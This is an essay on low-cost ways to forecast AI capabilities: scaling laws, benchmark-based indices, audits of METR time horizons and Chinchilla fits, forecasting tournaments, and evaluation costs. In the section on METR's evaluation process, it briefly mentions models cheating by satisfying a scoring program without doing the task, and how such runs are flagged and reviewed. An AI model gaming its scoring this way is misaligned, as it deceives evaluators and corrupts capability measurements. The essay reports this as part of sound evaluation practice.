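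Using checkpoints from partway through a training run can make forecasts inaccurate, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which brings a final improvement in loss that earlier checkpoints lack. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the size of this improvement depends on the model, the amount of data and the settings, so a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, lowering the learning rate before measuring the loss reduced the squared prediction error by 98%.

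Ajroldi and colleagues keep one long run going at a constant learning rate and, at several points, branch off a short run to produce a finished model. They estimate that this roughly halved the computing power their experiments needed.

Choshen and colleagues found that larger pilot models generally improved predictions, but one unusual training run could distort a curve, and adding a bigger model sometimes made the prediction worse. They suggest training at least five models, and note that several small ones can be more useful than one large one. In the Pythia family, predictions were still reliable for a model 34 times larger than those used to fit the curve.

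They also tried a method that needs even less computing power, because it takes part of the curve from another model family and requires only one model from the new one. It predicted the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model called OLMo to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter version. Its prediction for a 175-billion-parameter OPT model, based on an 8.7-billion-parameter one, was off by 37%. A forecaster with very little money might still try it for smaller jumps in model size.

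### Two famous sweeps, and what the literature leaves out

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on up to 23 billion tokens. A single run at both limits would now cost about $360. They concluded that a model ten times larger needs only about 5.5 times as much data. Two years later, the Chinchilla researchers used more than 400 training runs and concluded that data and model size should grow at about the same rate. In the meantime, developers had followed the earlier advice and trained several large models on too little data.

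Other researchers later traced much of the disagreement to details such as how the learning rate changes during training and which parameters to count. These choices affect small models most, which is a problem for anyone who can't train larger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments*, however, found that six different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable curves, and that thorough tuning mattered far more than the counting method.

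To learn from earlier sweeps, an outsider needs to know what the researchers did, and *(Mis)Fitting* shows how often papers leave this out. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 45 fitted a formula, but only 28 described how. Fifteen didn't explain how they had counted parameters or training FLOP. Only 19 shared their analysis code, and only 17 provided the models' scores or checkpoints. An outsider can't properly refit the curves in the other 34 without enough chips to repeat the experiments. Publishing a table of losses would take the researchers almost no effort.

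The survey also suggests that modest sweeps are normal. Most of the papers used only models below a billion parameters, and 13 used models above two billion. Most papers that reported the number of data points behind a curve used fewer than 50. A 75-run sweep is therefore fairly respectable by the standards of this literature, but the survey found no consensus on how far anyone can safely extrapolate.

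### Ways to make the fit cheaper

Companies also have reason to save money on pilot runs, since fitting and checking a curve at industrial scale can cost millions of dollars, according to *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method chooses runs one at a time. After each result, it finds several curves that fit the data about equally well, then picks the next run by how much it should reduce the disagreement between their predictions for large models, relative to the run's cost. On a set of eight forecasting problems, the method was often nearly as accurate as fitting a curve to the complete data, while using about 10% of the compute.

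*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to choose which runs to do and to predict the results of the rest. The method starts with runs that need little compute and gradually allows larger ones. On Ajroldi and colleagues' released data, predictions made with 1% of the total compute were within 1.6% of the full sweep's on average, even at 10^29 FLOP. That result varied a good deal between repeated searches. With 5% of the compute, the average gap fell below 0.4%.

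A curve that agrees with the full sweep could still be wrong about a model trained with 10^29 FLOP, because the full sweep could be wrong too. Both studies also chose from already completed runs, and Jha and colleagues say the real test will be to use their method on a new, large sweep. Another approach is to stop unpromising runs early, and *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) reports that this gives a comparable curve with less compute.

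The most useful saving for a small group may come from how Videau and colleagues choose which models to train. They train small models on varying amounts of data, and models of varying size on little data. This leaves out the large models trained on a lot of data, which use most of the compute in a normal grid. On one dataset, this reduced the sweep from 5.0 × 10^22 to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or from about $88,000 to $9,000. On another, a sweep costing about $1,100 predicted the three runs of about 10^22 FLOP with an average error of 1.2%. Each of those runs would cost about $17,600.

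However, the low-compute sweep worked only with the right formula. With the Chinchilla formula, the error on the same three runs was 14.6%. Videau and colleagues also needed less tuning because they took their learning rates and batch sizes from rules that other researchers had already derived from thousands of runs. Ajroldi and colleagues found that such rules vary considerably between studies, so a group with different data or a different kind of model might not be able to do the same.

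### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. Much of current models' skill at reasoning and using tools comes from this second stage, which is much harder for outsiders to study with little computing power.

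Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of computing on Nvidia GB200 chips at Meta for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $1 million, which is a low estimate because the GB200 is newer and more expensive than the H100. They measured the share of maths problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve with three main unknowns: the highest success rate the model would reach, how steeply it would improve, and how much compute it would need to get halfway to that rate.

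The curves worked well, but only over short distances. In most experiments, Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted its progress up to 16,000. In their largest experiment, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 50,000. Such a pilot run uses half as much compute as the run it predicts, whereas a good loss curve can extrapolate by a factor of ten or a hundred.

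Very small experiments aren't much use for fitting a scaling curve. The researchers usually discarded data from the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, about $3,750 worth, because including it made the fits less stable. They also found that methods that look best with little compute can do worse than others when given more. They write that the dependence on large experiments excludes most academics.

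Universities have done some work on this scale. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between universities in San Diego, Pittsburgh and Abu Dhabi, used about 120,000 hours on H200 chips to study how to divide compute between making more attempts at each problem and training for more steps. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off at a point that depended on the starting model and the problems, so an outsider can't simply apply the study's numbers to another company's model. The study used as many chip-hours as twelve UK Gateway awards provide, so it is little evidence that an ordinary academic group could do the same.

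Models can also use more compute when they answer a question, by writing longer reasoning or making several attempts. Measuring how much this helps requires no training. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, a third of the compute needed to train on one. Suppose a forecaster gives an 8-billion-parameter open model 1,000 maths problems and lets it attempt each 16 times, as Khatri and colleagues did in their tests, then repeats this with answer limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. If every answer reached its limit, the experiment would take about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

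Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. At 10% of peak speed, the experiment would need about 45 H100-hours, or $110. This estimate leaves out the extra computation for long answers, but an academic could afford even several times that amount. The curve would describe one small model, and the slope could be quite different for a model trained with more reinforcement learning.

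### Why loss doesn't tell you what a model can do

Most tokens that count towards a model's loss are unrelated to whether it can find a security flaw or prove a theorem. Many tasks also require the model to get several steps right. If a task has ten independent steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the task's success rate.

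In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, including well-known benchmarks. They found that only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and then down, got worse, or jumped suddenly.

Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, one dataset seemed to give better results on a question-answering task, but the other seemed better when they measured loss on computer code. Sometimes the models were too similar to reveal a trend. On one benchmark, a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses showed no trend, while a study with a wider range showed one. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that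 some of the 61% of tasks that were irregular might look more predictable with better experiments.

There is good evidence on the other side. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. In a check of this finding on a few easy benchmarks, two model designs followed a common trend. Average results over many tasks also follow steadier trends than results on single tasks. Ajroldi and colleagues found that their models' average error on a suite of tasks fell consistently as compute rose.

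These findings are compatible. For a developer that keeps its training data fixed, a lower loss is a good sign that a new design is better, even if nobody knows yet which tasks it will improve. A forecaster comparing several companies' models can't assume the models were trained on the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially in task performance. Even when models with equal loss are equally capable, someone has to test a model at that loss to measure its ability.

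Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between pretraining loss and a model's results, because it can greatly improve those results after the pretraining loss is fixed. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on o1. Even a perfect forecast of both models' pretraining loss would not have predicted that increase.

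## What can be forecast without training any model?

Forecasters can predict what models will be able to do from test scores rather than loss, and anyone can download many of these scores. A laptop is enough to use them to predict how stronger models will do on a hard task, or to check someone else's trend line. Asking experts or bots for probabilities is also cheap. Most of the expense comes earlier, from running the tests.

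### Predicting hard tasks from simple benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues built their observational scaling laws from the scores of 77 open models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, school maths, programming and a few other skills. The team took scores from public leaderboards where possible and ran standard tests themselves to get the rest.

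A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so the eight columns contain a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, replaces them with a few weighted averages that preserve as much of the difference between models as possible. Three of these averages, which serve as each model's ability scores, explain about 97% of the variation. The first measures general ability and explains nearly 80% by itself, while the other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

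Within each model family, a straight-line fit of general ability against the logarithm of training compute explains over 90% of the variation in ability. The lines differ between families because some training recipes produce more ability from the same compute. Compute is therefore a poor guide to performance when a forecaster pools models from many families, and the ability scores are a better one.

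The last step connects ability to the task that the forecaster cares about:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w1·S1 + w2·S2 + w3·S3 + c

S1, S2 and S3 are a model's three ability scores. Fitting sets the weights w1, w2 and w3 and the constant c so that the predicted scores are close to the measured ones.

This formula gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which can explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a family's compute raises z by 2. If one model scores 5%, the next three, each with ten times more compute, will score 28%, 74% and 95%. Someone with results from only a few models could mistake this for a jump. Dozens of models from different families provide enough points near the bottom of the curve to estimate where it will turn upwards.

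Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $150,000 of H100 time). They then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks, which included unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, came from a study that had called them "emergent" because success seemed to appear without warning. Predictions from ability scores were accurate, and much better than predictions from training compute. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. This made the test harder, so there is less reason to worry that they changed it after seeing the data.

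There is less evidence about agents. Ruan and colleagues held out only the top tenth of models for testing on each of two agent benchmarks. That left GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other, so few that the method could have predicted them correctly by luck.

Ruan et al.'s best evidence comes from models that didn't exist when they fitted their curves. They published the curves in May 2024 and compared them that September with 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions were still accurate. But the test covered only four months and ended just before OpenAI released o1, its first model to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. For models trained that way, scores on simple benchmarks may predict performance on harder tasks less well, or the relationship may be different.

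Applying the method to a new task costs little if the models are open and their answers are short. Ruan and colleagues recommend a set of 12 models with 437 billion parameters in total. Giving every model 1,000 questions, at 1,000 tokens per question, would take about 9 × 10^17 FLOP. At 10% of a chip's peak speed, that is about 2.5 H100-hours, or $6. The actual cost would be higher, because the largest model has 180 billion parameters and needs at least five H100s to fit in memory, but most academics could still afford it.

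An observational scaling law predicts how a model with certain benchmark scores will do on a harder task, but the forecaster still has to predict when models will reach those scores. Extrapolating a model family's scores from its training compute requires knowing that compute, which companies seldom disclose for their leading models. The usual alternative is to extrapolate scores over time, but few benchmarks stay useful long enough to do this.

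### How a capability index joins benchmarks

To follow progress over many years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is another sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−k(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope k sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

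Researchers can put several benchmarks on one scale by using models that have scores on more than one of them. In this invented example, k is 1 for both benchmarks, and the easy one has a difficulty of zero.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | no score (5% predicted) | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | no score (95% predicted) | 50% | 3 |

Model B's score of 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 1 unit below that one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, so a forecaster can compare A with C even though they have no benchmark in common.

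Ho and colleagues do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They have 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table, and leave out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The calculation takes a few seconds at most. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

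The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues related these units to METR's time horizons and found that a model's horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. This formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Extending the trend to October 2028, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

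We can now check the trend against later results. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and adding 0.55 units a year to its score gives about 3.34 for the best models in November 2026, which the formula converts to a horizon of about 38 hours. Using the interval for the yearly gain gives a range of 24 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month, on a newer set of tasks. At the current doubling time, the difference between 27 and 38 hours is less than two months of progress. This is a very good result for a forecast made from reused scores, but one check is not enough for me to expect the line to stay straight until 2028.

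A forecast that is right about METR's tasks can still be wrong about a company's own work. Naam reports that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Giving each model a single number also hides specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. These estimates will change as stronger models are scored, and so will the capability estimates for other models, because both are calculated together.

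Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors, so this is not strictly an independent forecast. But Ho and colleagues released their code, and anyone who distrusts their choice of benchmarks can repeat the calculation with different ones.

### Auditing published results

Outsiders can also check experiments they could not afford to run. The Chinchilla researchers used three methods to estimate how developers should divide compute between model size and training data. One method, fitting a formula to the models' losses, gave a different answer from the other two. The researchers hadn't released the losses as a table, so *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed them from the paper's plots and fitted the formula again.

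The published curve did not fit the reconstructed data. The computer search for the best values had stopped too early, and rounding those values for the paper added further errors. The corrected fit agreed with the other two methods. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require over 600,000 training runs, but the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500.

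*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated this check with software that recovers data from published figures. The Chinchilla paper gave an interval about 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, while the new calculation gave one about 0.045 wide. For a run with 1,000 times more compute, these intervals imply errors in the best model size of about 0.3% and 17% either way, respectively.

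The central estimate stayed at about 0.50, so the advice to increase model size and data together still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust. The correction matters more to forecasters than to developers, because forecasters need to know how wrong the central estimate could be.

METR's time horizons are easier to audit because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve and found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

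Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check their curves, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

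Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves were almost identical to METR's, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But there may be another unusually flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those METR has, and a steady trend in horizons could then hide a slowdown or a leap in ability from forecasters.

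The future trend in METR's data is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. More careful statistics won't show which is right without measurements that nobody has taken yet.

Existing data also cannot show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, which affects any extrapolation to long tasks. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent that completes half of two-hour tasks will complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour ones. If the risk falls during the task, the agent will complete more of the longer tasks than that. Several analysts had concluded from METR's data that the risk does fall.

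Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this conclusion doesn't follow, because when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a rising, constant or falling risk can each produce the same gently sloping horizon curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide some extra information, but using it requires assumptions that researchers can't check against the data. Zhao concludes that researchers need experiments in which agents attempt the same task at several lengths. Someone would have to write those tasks and pay to run the agents.

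ErnestScribbler examined the human completion times that METR assigns to tasks. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from only a few successful attempts or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals on models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. These changes hardly affect the doubling time, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

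An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose the strongest professionals attempted the longest tasks and finished them in half the time a typical professional would need. The true length of those tasks would be twice METR's figure. There are about 8.7 doublings between GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes and the recent figure of 27 hours. Doubling the longer horizon would raise the count to 9.7 and shorten the average doubling time by about a tenth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

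AI wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's analysis. For audits like this one, access to the right data is now a bigger obstacle than programming skill.

### Asking people and bots

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). One question was when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

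Nobody will be able to score most of those answers for many years. The question is also very demanding, since a single occupation in which AI lags would delay the date. A median of 2050 is therefore compatible with AI overtaking most professionals much earlier.

Forecasting tournaments provide quicker feedback because their questions resolve within months. The forecasting website Metaculus compares professional forecasters with bots, which are AI systems that people set up to answer the questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten professionals answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

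The next comparison used questions from May to August and ended in a statistical tie. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), the ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, using the institute's own forecasting benchmark.

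One person with a good bot can now compete with a professional team on questions like these. Five attempts at each of 297 questions would cost about $1,500, assuming model fees of $1 per attempt. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers bot makers $175,000 in prizes a year, so a few may make a profit. For beginners, Metaculus also publishes surveys that compare bot makers' methods with their results.

Success on these questions is only weak evidence that bots can predict AI progress several years ahead. A forecast of Tesla's deliveries can draw on many past reports, but AI has never automated most research, so there is no similar record to use. Bots also rely on the same charts as human forecasters. If METR's time horizons are misleading, many bots may make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it.

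### Relying on other people's measurements

All of these methods depend on measurements that somebody else chose and paid for. METR's choice of tasks, for instance, has some effect on the trend it reports. When METR (2026) released its current set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

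Alexander Barry, who has done statistical work for METR, points out that METR's public data mark which times are estimates. An outsider can therefore exclude the estimates, but this would remove 26 of the 31 longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. With so few informative tasks left, small choices in the analysis have larger effects. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

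Reusing data can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so finding the same trend on both websites doesn't confirm it. Ho and colleagues' projection in weeks also depends partly on METR's data, because they used METR's horizons to convert capability into time.

Outsiders also have to wait for the data. The public chart that Nguyen and Fithian reproduced in October ended with Claude Mythos, a model from May.

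## What does it cost to measure the newest models?

Outsiders can test a new model as soon as it goes on sale. Running a set of agent benchmarks once typically costs between several hundred dollars and $10,000 per model, which many research groups could afford once or twice. But to plot a trend, they have to test every important release on tasks hard enough to challenge the newest models. Measuring time horizons also requires finding out how long the tasks take people, which can cost more than running the models.

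### A time-horizon evaluation from start to finish

METR begins by getting the model to run properly. For an unreleased model, METR's staff have to set up access controls and deal with faults in an unfamiliar interface. For an open model, they need a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps none of the data, because METR wants to keep its tasks private.

The next step is elicitation, which means finding a set-up in which the model performs as well as it can. METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Skipping this step would save time but could distort a trend line. If a new model fails because it writes commands in a format the scaffold doesn't accept, its low score will look like a slowdown in AI progress.

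METR then does its roughly 1,000 runs, six per task, on a separate, larger test set. In theory these take a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and whether it cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

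A test by the technology site VentureBeat gives a rough idea of the model fees. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, four models each made 15 attempts to repair faults in a program of about 8,400 lines. Each set of 15 attempts cost $89 with Claude Fable 5.2, $29 with Claude Opus 5.5, $10 with Kimi K3.1 Pro and $1 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At Fable's price of about $6 an attempt, 1,000 runs would cost about $5,900. METR's tasks could cost much more or less than that, since some take a person seconds and others more than a day.

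Staff time could easily cost more. If two people earning $150,000 a year each spent two weeks on an evaluation, their pay for that time would come to about $11,500. Even with its free computing credits, METR doesn't test every model. After its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and it attributes such gaps partly to limited capacity.

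### Timing people

METR uses the term "baseline" for a timed human attempt at a task. The people it hires for this have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this sample is far too small and unrepresentative. METR's original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which supplied nearly all of the study's tasks longer than a minute. There were about three attempts per task, and probably fewer for the hardest ones. METR found the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so people who worked slowly earned more.

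The complaint about pay is the weakest of these, because METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received their full rate times that average. On a task that averages four hours, a contractor who earns $75 an hour and has a one in three chance of being fastest would forfeit an expected $100 by working slowly. They would have to add more than 80 minutes to come out ahead.

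The small sample matters more for estimates of single tasks than for averages over many tasks. In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the typical spread between people was a factor of about 2.3. With three people per task, the average time for a single task is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, which is too imprecise to be of much use for judging that task. Over 100 tasks, independent errors would mostly cancel and leave an error of about 5%. If METR's contacts are all unusually fast programmers, that bias doesn't cancel, but like other errors common to every task, it doesn't change the doubling time.

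In January, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the study's main authors answered critics in general, without naming Witkin. The author accepts that horizons for individual models are imprecise and that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, but defends the long-run trend, arguing that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. The author explains that METR had done the least work that would give a robust result because building tasks and timing people were both "super expensive".

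This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but it is less convincing for the last year or two, which forecasters usually extend. The note reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double about 3.3 times in a year. If METR's task lengths are right at the bottom of that year's range but twice the true figure at the top, horizons doubled only 2.3 times, and the real doubling time was 5.1 months. If the lengths at the top are instead half the true figure, the real doubling time was 2.8 months.

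The choice of tasks has already affected estimates of the recent trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates also used somewhat different models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

### The rising price of harder tasks

The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Having more long tasks makes the measurements more precise. The January expansion raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours.

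METR's November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks.

Timing people on such tasks is very expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than $1 million. With bonuses, the contractors in Witkin's account could earn between $75 and $250 an hour. At those rates, 3,200 hours would cost between $240,000 and $800,000. A total above $1 million is still believable, but it assumes more expensive specialists or includes other costs, such as failed attempts.

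The best public models have horizons of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, so they would complete half of the 32-hour tasks within about a month. The trend projects a 270-hour horizon for late 2027, and measuring it would require tasks of about that length. Two baselines for each of 50 such tasks would take 27,000 hours and cost over $8 million at the same rate. If the number of tasks stays the same, the cost of timing people doubles each time the horizon does. METR can keep costs down by estimating task lengths instead, but that brings back the error Cunningham warned about.

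The November update also included open-ended tasks that a program can't score reliably. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, according to Newsroom America. These results matter for forecasts because reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and progress on those tasks may not carry over to the rest of research.

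Open-ended tasks also require paying experts for every new model. METR can reuse a baseline for later models, but experts have to read each new model's designs. If a model produces 20 designs and two researchers each spend an hour on every design, the review takes 40 hours of expert time.

### Keeping a trend line current

A forecaster who can't pay for new tasks can still run existing benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. That averages about $490 to run one model on one benchmark, or $4,400 to run it on all nine.

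Costs vary widely around the average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected costs for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, the median run cost $140 and the most expensive $2,829. Some other tests are expensive for every agent. Hugging Face estimates that PaperBench, which requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $1,300 for another model to grade the work.

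Suppose a forecaster tests six important new models a year. The table adds up model fees and the cost of any computing the benchmark itself requires, but leaves out salaries.

| Tests | One model, once | Six models, once | Six models, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agent benchmarks, at median prices | $790 | $4,700 | $38,000 |
| Nine agent benchmarks, at the leaderboard's average | $4,400 | $26,700 | $213,000 |
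| Seven agent benchmarks, at the highest recorded prices | $7,600 | $45,800 | $366,000 |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | $57,000 | $456,000 |

The newest models are usually closer to the third row than the first. In the second row, one pass through all six models costs slightly more than a UK Gateway award is worth, and eight passes cost more than eight awards. These awards don't cover closed models.

Hugging Face suggests running the leaderboard eight times to make it statistically credible, which would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Whether a forecaster should pay for repeats depends on the question they are asking. For example, on a benchmark of 50 tasks, a model might always pass a third, always fail a third, and pass the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks of around two hours. The standard error of its score, as a measure of ability on that kind of task, would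 be about 7 percentage points after one pass and still about 6 after eight.

Most of that error comes from the choice of the 50 tasks, and running them again can't reduce that part. Running 400 different tasks once each would cost the same as eight passes and cut the error to 2.5 points, but nobody has written those tasks. Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same 50 tasks, because eight passes cut the error due to luck in individual runs from about 6 points to 2.

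Repeated runs are also the only way to measure reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents' success rate can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when they must succeed in all eight. A forecast of when businesses will leave agents unsupervised should probably use the eight-run figure. By April 2026, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. That seems a sensible use of its money, but it interrupted a series of public results that forecasters with less money could have used.

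### Why prices fall while bills rise

The overall cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or increased between April 2024 and November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026). The price of running frontier models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even though the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for the most cost-effective models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year.

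Both trends can hold at once because they follow different models. Say the best model costs $1,000 to test this year. Next year, a smaller model might reach the same score for $100, while the new best model might cost $3,000 because it is larger and writes more reasoning before it answers. A forecaster who wants to know how far AI has advanced needs to test the $3,000 model. Costs can also differ widely between models at a single moment. In VentureBeat's results, Fable passed 10 of its 15 attempts for $89, and DeepSeek passed 4 for $1.

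If frontier testing costs tripled every year, the cost of running six models once would rise from $26,700 to about $80,000 next year and $240,000 the year after. If costs grew 18-fold a year, it would reach about $480,000 next year. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and the data are now a year old, so these figures illustrate the risk but are poor predictions of what anyone will pay.

Falling prices help forecasters study how capabilities spread. They can test cheap models to forecast when criminals or small firms will be able to afford what only the best model can do today, and testing for the same level of capability costs less each year.

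Rising spending also makes trends in benchmark scores harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues associate roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with higher spending on answers; at a fixed cost, scores improved about half as fast. A forecaster with little money could plot the best score that, say, $500 will buy each year. This line would underestimate what the richest users can do, but it would be a fair measure of affordable AI, and the forecaster would know the yearly cost in advance.

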